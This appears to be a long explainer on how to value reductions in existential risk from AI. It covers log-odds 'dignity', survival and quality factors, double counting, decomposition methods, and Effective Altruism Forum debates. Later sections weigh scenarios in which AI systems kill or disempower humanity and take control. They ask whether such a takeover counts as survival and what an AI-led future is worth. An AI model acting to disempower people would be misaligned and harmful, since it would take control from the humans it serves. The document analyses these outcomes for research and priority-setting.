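Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed another measure in 2022, partly as a joke. It uses the odds of survival, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a project that doubles these odds, adding one bit to their base-2 logarithm, helps humanity die with one more point of "dignity".

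Yudkowsky's motive for using log odds was psychological. As *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains, people who think survival very unlikely may keep themselves going by believing that one of their plans makes it likely. Yudkowsky suggests that they keep their beliefs and make raising the log odds of survival their goal. Log odds can always go up, so someone who expects failure can still make progress.

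Equal gains in bits can add very different amounts of expected value. With F at 10%, doubling the odds of survival, a gain of one bit, adds about 10 basis points of future value if S starts at 1% and rises to 1.98%, but 167 if S starts at 50% and rises to 66.7%. Removing the last 1% of risk adds an infinite number of bits, because the chance of catastrophe falls to zero, but it raises S by one percentage point.

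Averaging log odds can even lead someone to choose the policy with the lower chance of survival. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, depending on an unknown fact about AI. The uncertain policy is better, with an overall chance of 0.55%. But someone who averages the log odds of its two possibilities gets −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the other policy, and so chooses wrongly. If they average the probabilities first, they get −7.5 bits and choose correctly. Someone who scores policies by average log odds therefore has a reason to avoid learning the fact, even though learning it wouldn't lower the chance of survival.

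Log odds are easier to defend as a short-term guide. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because a loss would leave them nothing to bet with. Similarly, when survival is unlikely and many more chances to improve it lie ahead, steady proportional gains may do more for the final probability than one all-or-nothing gamble. But the purpose of those gains is still to raise the final probability, and log odds leave out F.

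### Future populations and theories of value

Neither survival units nor basis points of future value require an estimate of how many people will ever live. A comment on the microdoom post gives this as a reason to use microdooms. Someone who expects 10<sup>20</sup> future people and someone who expects 10<sup>40</sup> can still compare projects by the number of microdooms averted. Unlike microdooms, basis points of future value also reflect changes in the quality of surviving futures.

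Without such a unit, the estimated value of the same research depends on how large the future is assumed to be, as another comment on the post shows. The commenter takes a median career of 31 microdooms, assumes that 10<sup>36</sup> people could live in the Milky Way, and calculates about 10<sup>22</sup> expected future lives for each second of research. If civilisation instead stays on Earth and has room for 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the low figure that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the entire career saves about 3 billion. The commenter also doubted the larger result, because most research has little influence and someone else might have done it later anyway.

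People who share a unit can still disagree about how long the danger lasts. Microdooms measure total existential risk over all time, so a project that makes one decade safer averts more of them if that decade is the only dangerous one than if a hundred other dangerous decades follow. S covers only this century, so people with different views of later risk can agree on a project's gain in S, though they may disagree about how much of that gain will last.

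The unit also hides disagreement about what makes a future good. On one theory, value grows in proportion to the resources a good civilisation uses, and F might be only 1%. On another, extra resources soon stop adding value, and F might be 80%. Raising S by one percentage point then gains one basis point of future value on the first theory and 80 on the second. These figures are not directly comparable, because each is measured against a different theory's best feasible future.

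This matters in practice to anyone unsure which theory is true. Suppose they give each theory a 50% chance and can either raise S by one point or, for the same money, secure better use of distant resources. The second option gains 40 basis points on the resource-hungry theory and nothing on the other. Raising S looks better on average, gaining 40.5 basis points against 20 for better use of resources. But this average assumes that the best feasible future is equally valuable on both theories. If it is worth ten times as much on the resource-hungry theory, the averages become 45 for raising S and 200 for better use of resources, measured in the smaller unit, and the ranking reverses. Anyone who averages across the theories therefore has to choose an exchange rate between them, because the basis point doesn't provide one.

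## Counting the lost future once

Once gains and losses share a unit, people can add them up, but the sum is right only if no two entries cover the same value. The adviser in the orchard added the benefit of fertiliser to a loss that already included it, counting 20 crates twice. Estimates of AI's stakes can contain the same mistake. This can happen when someone measures gains from one baseline and losses from another, or when two estimates, each sensible by itself, cover some of the same worlds.

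### Gains and losses from different baselines

Suppose that a world without advanced AI is worth 4, a good future with advanced AI is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0. If humanity builds advanced AI, it has an 80% chance of the good future and a 20% chance of extinction. Building it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than the world without it. The same answer comes from taking the world without AI as the baseline, so that the good future is a gain of 6 and extinction is a loss of 4:

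0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 − 0.8 = 4

A safety project that makes extinction less likely adds 0.1 for each percentage point of probability it moves from extinction to the good future, because the good future is worth 10 more than extinction. Relative to the world without AI, 4 of that 10 is averted loss and 6 is gain. The 10 lost in extinction already includes the 6 by which AI improves the world, so an advocate who adds the two to get 16 would overstate the project's value by 60%.

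A critic of AI can make the opposite mistake by measuring the gain relative to the world without AI (6) and the loss relative to the good AI future (10). At an 80% chance of survival, the sum is then 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, which is too low, and this error can change the decision. With these values, building AI is better than never building it whenever the chance of survival is above 40%, but the critic's sum is positive only above 62.5%. At 50%, building AI gains 1, while the critic's sum is −2.

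Any single baseline gives the right difference between the two options:

| Baseline, worth 0 | Never building AI | Building AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The world without AI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The good AI future | −6 | −2 | 4 |

Ratios are less robust. In the first row, building AI looks twice as good as not building it, and in the last row it looks a third as bad. So calling one option "twice as good" means little unless the speaker says where zero is.

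People can change the baseline partway through an argument if they change it for every outcome. In Forethought's model, MacAskill and Trammell do this when they consider aliens. If no life from Earth settled space, aliens might put its resources to good use. A worthless AI that spread from Earth and took those resources would then leave the universe worse off than if life on Earth had ended. On their usual scale, this takeover is so far below zero that it falls outside the band around zero and counts, absurdly, as survival. They therefore measure value from the takeover for this comparison. If the takeover was worth −2 and extinction 0, the takeover becomes 0 and extinction becomes 2. Raising the takeover to 0 while leaving extinction at 0 would mix two baselines in the same calculation.

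### The same worlds under two headings

Double counting can happen even when everyone agrees on the baseline. In the running example, the expected future falls 92 points short of the best feasible one. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, the 20 that end in catastrophe account for 20 of those points, and the shortfall in the 80 that survive accounts for the other 72.

One person, who works on catastrophes, multiplies the 20% risk by the full value of the future and reports a loss of 20 points. Another, who works on the quality of the future, observes that F is 10% and reports a loss of 90. Together they report 110 points, which is more than the best feasible future is worth. The second person has charged a 90-point shortfall to all 100 worlds, including the 20 that end in catastrophe, and those worlds have nothing left to lose. The excess is 0.2 × 90 = 18 points. In general:

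1 − S × F = (1 − S) + (1 − F) − (1 − S)(1 − F)

Here that is 92 = 20 + 90 − 18. The 18 is the interaction term, the gain that appears only when both factors improve, and corresponds to the upper right corner of the square described earlier. Adding only the two strips beside that corner, worth 2 and 72 points, leaves it out, while adding 20 and 90 counts it twice.

Eliminating catastrophe would gain 20 points if F had already reached 100%, and perfecting the future would gain 90 points if S had already reached 100%. Both figures are correct under those conditions. But each requires the other improvement to have come first, which can't be true of both, so adding them doesn't give the total gain.

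Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes the same problem with donors in place of factors. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit. If either had not given, the project would have produced nothing, so each can truthfully claim to have added 15 units, and their claims total 30. Each could instead have funded a separate project that produces 10 units. A donor who considers only their own effect prefers 15 units to 10, so together they produce 15 units when they could have produced 20.

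A total above 100 points is an obvious sign of error, but it occurs only when S and F add up to less than 100%. At S = 65% and F = 50%, one end of Forethought's range, the true gap is 67.5 points, but adding the two losses gives 85, which looks plausible. At the other end, with S = 99% and F = 1%, the true gap is 99.01 points and the sum is 100. That 0.99-point error is small compared with the total, but it is almost as large as the one point that the catastrophe estimate contributes.

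### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The same care applies to a single action that changes both the risk and the quality of the future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi split such an action's effect into two parts that always add up to the total:

ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The symbols have these meanings:

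- x is the action under assessment, and b is the baseline action, in which a person wastes the time or money under their control.
- ΔEV<sub>x</sub> is the overall impact of x, meaning how much more expected value it produces than b.
- P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes action x, and P<sub>b</sub> is the same probability for b.
- K<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of the future if the person takes action x and no existential catastrophe occurs, and K<sub>b</sub> is the same value for b.

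P and K correspond to S and F, except that K can be measured in any unit. MacAskill and Assadi call the first part of the sum the action's existential impact and the second part its trajectory impact.

The overall impact is P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>. Subtracting P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>b</sub> and adding it back gives four terms, which group into the two parts of the formula. Like the product, the formula assigns catastrophe a value of zero. If a catastrophe left some value Z whichever action the person took, the existential impact would be (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)(K<sub>b</sub> − Z), because preventing a catastrophe gains only the difference in value between the two futures.

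MacAskill and Assadi call their bioterrorism example Strong World Government. Forming the government is x and keeping separate governments is b. With the value of surviving under separate governments set at 100, P<sub>b</sub> is 99%, P<sub>x</sub> is 100%, K<sub>b</sub> is 100 and K<sub>x</sub> is 95. The two parts are:

- Existential impact: (100% − 99%) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 100% × (95 − 100) = −5

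The overall impact is −4. The government prevents a catastrophe in one world out of a hundred but lowers the quality of the future in all of them. With the risk at 1%, the government would be worth forming only if it lowered that quality by less than 1%. If it still lowered the quality by 5%, it would have to remove a risk of more than 5%.

MacAskill and Assadi use the two parts to restate Maxipok as a testable claim about the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. The claim is that any action with close to the greatest possible overall impact also has close to the greatest possible existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the first might have to achieve 88% of the second. Strong World Government is a counterexample, since the better choice has no existential impact.

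A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objected that this claim is much stronger than the rule of thumb Bostrom proposed. Before giving up a rule of thumb, the commenter wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. That is a fair complaint about the case against Maxipok, but it doesn't affect the formula, which would be just as useful to someone who thought cases like Strong World Government were rare.

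### Why the order matters

The formula changes survival first, while quality stays at its baseline, and then changes quality at the new level of survival. Changing them in the opposite order is equally valid algebra:

ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = P<sub>b</sub> (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>) + (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) K<sub>x</sub>

In Strong World Government, this changes the parts from +1 and −5 to +0.95 and −4.95. The total is still −4, and the difference hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for larger changes, such as closing the whole 92-point gap in the running example. If survival improves first, it accounts for 2 points and quality for 90. If quality improves first, survival accounts for 20 and quality for 72, because the 18-point interaction term is credited to whichever factor changes second.

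Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, uses instant coffee to explain why neither order is the right one. A cup of coffee needs both powder and water, but whichever is added second seems to produce all the pleasure of drinking it. Likewise, an AI catastrophe this century would come before most decisions about how to use distant resources, but that order doesn't settle how much credit each contribution deserves.

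Naszodi also uses census data from five countries to test how much the choice matters when explaining changes in the share of couples with equal levels of education. Part of the change comes from people's preferences about partners, part from how many men and women have each level of education, and part from the two together. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the change in preferences lowered the share when Naszodi kept the joint effect separate, but would appear to have raised it if the joint effect were assigned to preferences. The American and Portuguese data alone would not have revealed this problem.

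As long as F stays positive, a rise in S always increases S × F, so the order in which the changes are counted can't reverse the sign of survival's contribution. But the order can change which factor appears to contribute more. Suppose a programme raises S from 50% to 80% and F from 20% to 30%, which raises the expected value from 10% to 24%. If survival changes first, it accounts for 6 of the 14 points and quality for 8. If quality changes first, it accounts for 5 and survival for 9. Supporters of either cause could use the same programme as evidence that their side does more good.

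MacAskill and Assadi have good reason to put survival first. Because K<sub>b</sub> is the same for every action they compare, existential impact in their formula depends only on how much an action changes the chance of catastrophe. If quality came first, two actions that reduced the risk equally could have different existential impacts because one also improved the surviving futures. That would spoil their test of Maxipok, which is a rule about the chance of catastrophe. But for someone who wants to know how much each cause contributes, putting survival first is arbitrary, and it assigns the whole interaction term to quality.

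Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, finds the same algebra in several sciences. Frank's general form concerns a product of two quantities, b and x, and uses a prime for the value after the change:

Δ(bx) = b Δx + x′ Δb

This is MacAskill and Assadi's split if b is quality and x is survival. The biologist Ronald Fisher divided changes in a population's average fitness the same way, and economists use the method to study wage gaps. Fisher cared mostly about the first term, which he took to be the effect of natural selection. Economists often care more about the second, which may reveal discrimination. Frank argues that the split is pure algebra and has no causal meaning until someone decides what to hold fixed.

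### Ways to divide the interaction term

Demographers faced this problem decades before anyone raised it about the far future. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining the difference between two rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because more of its people are old, or because people of the same age die more often there. Kitagawa's method measures how much each reason contributes. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the method.

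Take two towns where, for simplicity, nobody under 65 dies. In the first, 10% of people are over 65 and 4% of them die each year, or 4 deaths per 1,000 residents. In the second, 30% are over 65 and 5% of them die, or 15 per 1,000. Kitagawa multiplies the difference in each factor by the two towns' average for the other. The share of people over 65 differs by 20 percentage points and their average death rate is 4.5%, so age accounts for 9 of the 11 extra deaths per 1,000. The death rate differs by one percentage point and the average share of people over 65 is 20%, so death rates account for the other 2.

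*Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies the method to breast cancer in Danish regions. According to the paper, the method works whenever one variable is the product of two others, one of which is generally a composition, such as the mix of ages in a town. S × F fits this description because possible worlds are divided between catastrophe and survival, and those that end in catastrophe contribute nothing, like the young people in the two towns. In the running example, S rises by 20 percentage points and the average of the starting and final F is 55%, so the method attributes 11 points of the increase in S × F to survival. F rises by 90 points and the average S is 90%, so it attributes 81 points to quality.

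This gives each factor half of the 18-point interaction term. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games leads to the same answer. The Shapley value of a component is its contribution averaged over every possible order. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of why services make up a growing share of economies, uses it to divide changes among six components. The resulting shares don't depend on any one order, treat the components symmetrically and add up to the total. When there are only two orders, the Shapley value is the simple average of the component's two contributions, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) explains. The average hides how far apart those contributions are, since 2 and 20 have the same average as 10 and 12.

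The even split also depends on how many factors people name. In Sempere's example, a government vaccinates children and a charity's reminders reach another 500,000 people. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one agent, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, each of them necessary. The effect on S × F can be much smaller. If S is the product of two equal chances, one of surviving AI and one of surviving everything else, quality's share of the 92 points falls only from 81 to 80.8.

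Kitagawa also developed a three-part version, in which the interaction is a separate term. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses three parts to explain changes in how exposed jobs are to AI: workers move between jobs, the jobs themselves change, and the two changes interact. Naszodi prefers this version because dividing a joint effect into individual contributions requires an arbitrary rule.

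A further method uses logarithms. In the running example, closing the gap multiplies S by 1.25 and F by 10, and so multiplies expected value by 12.5. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the proportional gains add:

ln 12.5 = ln 1.25 + ln 10, or 2.526 = 0.223 + 2.303

These are logarithms of S and F themselves, unlike the log odds in Yudkowsky's measure of dignity. Choi, Kim and Kim (2021), in *LMDI Decomposition Analysis of E-Waste Generation in the ASEAN*, show how to convert such figures into absolute amounts. They divide the change in the total by the change in its logarithm, then multiply each factor's logarithmic gain by the result. Here the multiplier is 92 / 2.526 = 36.4, which gives about 8.1 points to survival and 83.9 to quality, adding up to the full 92.

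Choi and colleagues apply the method to discarded electronics in Southeast Asia. They express the amount of waste as population × income per person × waste per unit of income. Indonesia's waste grew by 224,000 tonnes between 2015 and 2019. Rising income added 228,000 tonnes and population growth added 69,600, while a fall in waste per unit of income reduced the total by 73,600. Cámara-Aceituno, Hermoso-Orzáez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the driving forces of CO2 emissions in the European Union*, use the same approach for carbon emissions and find that economic activity raised them most, while lower energy use per unit of output reduced them most. The method fails if F starts at zero or is negative, because the logarithm is then undefined.

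| Method | Survival | Quality | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival first (MacAskill and Assadi) | 2 | 90 | Included in quality |
| Quality first | 20 | 72 | Included in survival |
| Even split (Kitagawa's two parts, Shapley) | 11 | 81 | Half in each |
| Logarithms | 8.1 | 83.9 | Divided by proportional gain |
| Three parts | 2 | 72 | 18 |

Every row adds up to 92. The last row is the most informative because a reader can work out the first three from it. Someone who sees only "11 and 81" can't tell how much of the gain requires both improvements.

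Percentage shares can mislead when the parts have opposite signs. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, reports that mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birth weights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95% of the improvement to lower mortality at a given weight, but they withdrew that figure because they had ignored the signs without explaining the calculation. The result also depended on the baseline, since the contribution of birth weights changed from +0.45 to −0.91 when they compared groups of years instead of two single years. In Strong World Government, where the parts are +1 and −5, trajectory impact is 125% of the net effect if the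 signs are kept and 83% of the combined size of the parts if they are ignored, so it is clearer to report the two values than either percentage.

### Shares of credit and decisions

A factor's share of the credit doesn't measure what a project on that factor would achieve. In the running example, a funder who eliminated all risk of catastrophe would gain 2 points if F stayed at 10%, but 20 points if other people were certain to raise F to 100% whatever the funder did. The even split's 11 points would be wrong in both cases. To estimate the project's gain, the funder needs the value of F that they expect the surviving futures to have.

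Sempere recommends that donors maximise their Shapley values instead of their individual effects. This works for Alice and Bob, since each would get 7.5 units of credit for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects. But they would make the same choice by comparing the totals of 15 and 20, without dividing any credit.

For most real projects, the order hardly matters because, as Frank notes, the product of two small changes is negligible. In the running example, a project that raises S and F by one basis point each gains 0.9001 basis points of future value, of which the interaction term accounts for only 0.0001. Disputes about attribution therefore mostly concern whole problems, such as how much of the future's lost value is due to extinction risk.

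### A procedure

These steps prevent both kinds of double counting. The following example uses the earlier values for AI and a programme that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% and the value of the good AI future from 10 to 12.

1. **Name one baseline.** State which outcome is worth zero and which action the programme competes with. Here extinction is worth zero, and the alternative is to build AI without the programme. The world without AI, worth 4, doesn't enter the sum, because neither option leads to it.
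2. **Value each outcome once.** The good future is worth 12 with the programme and 10 without it, and extinction is worth 0. The loss of the good future needs no entry of its own, because the gap between 0 and the good future already represents it.
3. **Compute the total.** The expected value is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 with the programme and 0.8 × 10 = 8 without it, so the programme gains 2.8.
4. **Attribute the total, if anyone needs the parts.** Survival alone gains 0.1 × 10 = 1, quality alone gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the interaction term is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The parts must add up to 2.8. Someone who credited the programme with 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 for preventing extinction and a further 2 for improving the future would get 3.2. The extra 0.4 comes from improving worlds that still end in extinction, and from improving the rescued worlds a second time.

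## AI takeover and futures worse than extinction

The AI programme in the last example could end only in a good future or in extinction. An AI takeover may fit neither outcome, because AI systems might kill or disempower everyone on Earth and still build a civilisation that lasts for billions of years and has some value. S and F both depend heavily on whether that counts as survival. Futures worse than extinction are also awkward, because making survival more likely makes them more likely too.

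### Human extinction and total extinction

MacAskill distinguishes two events that people call "extinction". Human extinction leaves nobody from the human lineage, which he defines to include descendant species, posthumans and uploaded human minds. Total extinction leaves no intelligent life that originated on Earth. If AIs killed every human and then settled the galaxy, that would be human extinction but not total extinction.

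Since the AIs would normally outlast a takeover, MacAskill thinks most work on AI safety does little to prevent total extinction. He lists four aims that a project might have:

- **A future at all:** ensure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future.
- **Better human futures:** improve the futures that humans control.
- **Better AI futures:** improve the futures that AIs control.
- **More human futures:** make it more likely that humans are in control.

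The list is not exhaustive, and many realistic projects would serve several of these aims at once.

### The Existential Choices Debate Week

MacAskill drew up the list for a debate that the Effective Altruism Forum held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked users how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, "on the margin", it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where "we" survive. "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no existing preference. "Our" referred to all intelligent life from Earth, so the question concerned total extinction. Preventing any other loss of the future, including permanent dictatorship, counted as increasing the value of futures where "we" survive.

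The forum's wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image. The comments are more informative than a tally would be, because people with similar worries about AI voted on opposite sides. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), William Kiely objected that the footnote on "our" completely changed the question's meaning, since an AI could kill every human this century without this counting as extinction, as long as the AI survived. Kiely ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and disagreed, despite thinking that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. Another user read his explanation and wondered whether he had misread the scale.

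Tremlett suggested a repair that would count a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world run by an intelligent AI with no consciousness or moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that people would have to agree about what is morally valuable before they could agree about what extinction is. He also asked how to classify a takeover by an AI with a little moral value in one of its components. He preferred to separate MacAskill's first and fourth aims (a future at all, and more human futures) from the second and third. That division is close to what most people mean by preventing an AI catastrophe, and applying it doesn't require a theory of consciousness. But it still groups an event that leaves nothing with one that may leave something.

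Forum user jackva thought separating the chance of survival from the value of surviving futures had little practical use, because few projects predictably help with only one of them. Preventing a takeover could well be the best work for both. Another user compared preventing a takeover to avoiding a serious car crash, which might kill you or leave you alive but much worse off.

Participants also disagreed about how likely total extinction is. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Moorhouse put it at much less than 1% this century, because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that even AIs didn't survive. MacAskill thought they should ask about a point of no return, in which an event this century kills *Homo sapiens* and most other mammals, no technological species evolves again, and all life dies out within about a billion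 years. He put the chance of this at 1% to 5%. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that the main route might be an engineered pandemic, because a technological culture like ours may be an evolutionary fluke that wouldn't recur.

MacAskill's estimate was lower by May 2026. In a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he gave less than a 1% chance to an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance to one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation.

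He also thought that if AIs disempower humanity, there is perhaps an 80% or higher chance that humans will still exist after 2100. Supporting all of current civilisation takes about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AIs that cared slightly about people could spare enough to keep some alive. They might do so from nostalgia, to honour a promise or to run experiments. Another commenter on Hutchinson's post found the arguments that disempowerment would lead to extinction quite compelling. Even if supporting people takes few resources, AIs might kill them while taking control. Zhang thought a death rate below 5% or above 95% more plausible than one around 35%.

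For the value of the long-term future, the number of people left alive matters less than what the AIs do with everything else.

### A ledger with three outcomes

Giving takeover its own row avoids the argument about definitions. Suppose the 20% risk in the running example is a 2% chance of total extinction plus an 18% chance of takeover, and that a takeover leaves a future worth 1% of the best feasible one.

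| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| AI takeover | 18% | 1% | 0.18% |
| Human-led future | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.18% |

If takeover counts as a failure to survive, S is 80% and F is 10%. Their product is 8%, which omits the remaining 0.18% of value. If takeover counts as survival, S is 98% and F falls to 8.18 / 98, or about 8.35%, because the average now includes the takeovers. The product is then 8.18%, the same total as 8% plus the omitted 0.18%.

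The comparison between the two factors depends on whether takeover counts as survival. If it doesn't, perfecting the surviving futures would gain 72 percentage points and removing all catastrophes would gain 2, so the shortfall in quality is 36 times the shortfall in survival. (The ratio is about 40 if we subtract the 0.18 points that takeovers already contribute from the 2.) If takeover does count as survival, the gains are 89.8 points and 0.167 points, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 540, even though no one's beliefs about the future have changed.

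Under MacAskill and Trammell's definition, this takeover counts as survival because its value of 1% is well over 0.1 percentage points from zero. If the takeover were worth 0.05%, it would count as a catastrophe and the ratio would be 36, but at 0.2% it would count as survival and the ratio would be nearly 550. Few people could say with any confidence which of those values is closer to the truth, so readers can learn very little from such a ratio unless they know whether takeover was counted as survival or catastrophe.

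The gain from any particular change doesn't depend on the labels:

| Change | Aim | Gain in basis points of future value |
|---|---|---|
| Move one percentage point of probability from extinction to takeover | A future at all | 1 |
| Move one percentage point from extinction to a human-led future | A future at all, more human futures | 10 |
| Move one percentage point from takeover to a human-led future | More human futures | 9 |
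| Raise the value of takeover futures from 1% to 2% | Better AI futures | 18 |
| Raise the value of human-led futures from 10% to 11% | Better human futures | 80 |

These changes are not equally difficult, so the table doesn't show which aim should get the money. But on these numbers, turning all 18 points of takeover into human-led futures would gain 162 basis points, while doing the same for all extinction would gain only 20.

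### What an AI-led future might be worth

The 1% in the ledger could represent a 10% chance that the AIs' civilisation is as good as a human-led one and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing. People often disagree about that figure because they disagree about whether the AIs, or any minds they create, would have experiences.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in Tremlett's symposium that AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. He therefore counted a takeover that destroyed the biosphere as extinction, and put its probability at about 90% this century without an enforced global ban on superintelligence. David Manheim similarly argued that, because nobody knows how to create sentience, an uncontrolled AI would by default fill space with something that feels nothing. But this ignorance is weak evidence that sentience would be absent, since people who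 don't know what produces it could create it by accident.

Sentience alone wouldn't make the future good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest that a misaligned AI might create vast numbers of digital minds to do its work and, if its goals had nothing to do with welfare, wouldn't care how they felt. They think a future shaped by human values would be better on nearly every moral view. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a reply to them, very tentatively finds it plausible that unaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans. An agent indifferent to human values would also have no reason to be cruel or to fill other planets with wildlife.

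If the best uses of matter and energy are enormously better than ordinary ones, almost nobody will produce them by accident, and an AI that pursues some unrelated goal would create almost none of the possible value. This is a further argument against AI-led futures, but it also counts against many human-led ones, since people may use distant resources for status, tradition or national rivalry. It lowers the 10% in the ledger as well as the 1%.

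Moorhouse describes a deeper split between people who think a great future must carry on recognisably human values and people who expect it to be radically different, perhaps in its inhabitants as well as their values. The second group might rate some AI-led futures above most human-led ones. If takeover were worth 15% in the ledger, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control would lower expected value by 5 basis points. Few safety researchers would accept that figure, and their case for human control depends on rejecting it.

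Very little effort goes into making AI-led futures better. MacAskill says there is almost no interest, even latent, in ensuring that a misaligned AI that kills everyone at least produces a somewhat better future than it otherwise would. Matthew Barnett, who thinks total extinction is extremely unlikely over the next several decades, argued in Tremlett's thread that ensuring a good transition to artificial life was more useful work. That work covers AIs that people willingly hand power to, as well as those that seize it.

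### If aliens would settle space instead

Extinction has a value of 0 on this scale because we assume that nobody else would use the resources Earth's civilisation leaves behind. Suppose instead that aliens have a 50% chance of eventually settling the same region, and that they would create a future worth 6% if they did. The expected value after extinction would then be 3%. Since the scale counts only the difference that life from Earth makes, we subtract 3 points from every future in which that life takes the resources first.

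| Outcome | Value if space would stay empty | Value if aliens might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | 0% | 0% |
| AI takeover | 1% | −2% |
| Human-led future | 10% | 7% |

Extinction is still at zero, but takeover is now worse than extinction. MacAskill and Trammell move their zero point in this case. Moving a percentage point of probability from extinction to a human-led future gains 7 basis points instead of 10. Moving it from takeover to a human-led future still gains 9, because aliens lose the resources whether AI or humans get them. The prospect of good aliens therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction but not for preventing takeover.

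Adjusting for aliens strengthens the case for preventing extinction if they would do harm. If they would create a future worth −6%, the human-led future is worth 13% on the adjusted scale and takeover is worth 4%. The adjustment would be smaller if aliens arrived very late or could reach only part of the region.

### When survival does harm

The gambles that define the value scale also define negative values. A future is worth −40% if extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a 2 in 7 chance of the best feasible future and a 5 in 7 chance of that future. A future at −40% is far outside the band around zero, so it counts as survival even though it is worse than extinction.

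Suppose that 70% of surviving futures are worth +0.2, or 20% of the best feasible future, and 30% are worth −0.4. Then:

F = 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.02

If the split is 65% to 35% instead:

F = 0.65 × 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.4 = −0.01

Raising S, the chance of survival, by one percentage point gains 2 basis points of future value in the first case and loses 1 in the second. The effect becomes negative when the share of good futures falls below two-thirds. Nobody can estimate that share to within five percentage points, so a person who finds these values plausible can't tell whether preventing extinction does good or harm.

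Small changes in moral judgment have the same effect. At the original 70/30 split, F becomes negative if someone values the bad futures below about −0.47, which is a sixth worse than originally assumed. It also becomes negative if a cautious person weights a 30% chance of disaster as others would weight a 35% chance, though that person is no longer simply maximising expected value.

Improving the surviving futures helps whether F is positive or negative. Turning 5% of them from bad to good adds 0.03 to F, because each rises by 0.6. With S at 80%, that gains 240 basis points. Eliminating every catastrophe would gain only 40 basis points if F were +0.02, and would do harm if F were −0.01. JackM voted against the statement in the debate week for much the same reason, arguing that digital minds might flourish or suffer, so preventing extinction had an expected value near zero, whereas improving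 how people treat such minds was robustly good. John Salter went further, thinking that the far future had negative value on average, so preventing extinction multiplied the harm.

Other voters thought the future was probably good, and some thought preventing extinction was the safer choice because so many moral views support it. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* argues that work on preventing extinction deserves its priority only if the expected value of human survival is highly positive. If F is positive but only +0.02, survival and each basis point of its probability are worth only a fifth as much as in the running example.

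F also doesn't show which futures were averaged to produce it. A guaranteed future worth 2% and the 70/30 mixture both give an F of +0.02, but only the mixture contains disasters that someone might prevent. Anyone who takes negative futures seriously should therefore list them separately.

### Whether good futures outweigh bad ones

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that, on most views that value the welfare of conscious beings, positive futures outweigh negative ones. They assume that nearly all expected value or disvalue lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

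Their first attempt extends today's world into space, and it is inconclusive. There are between 100 million and 10 billion times as many insects and spiders as people, and many wild animals may experience more suffering than pleasure. Their model gives a positive result if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative one if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth of a person under the first rule and a hundredth under the second, which is enough for wild animals to dominate the sum.

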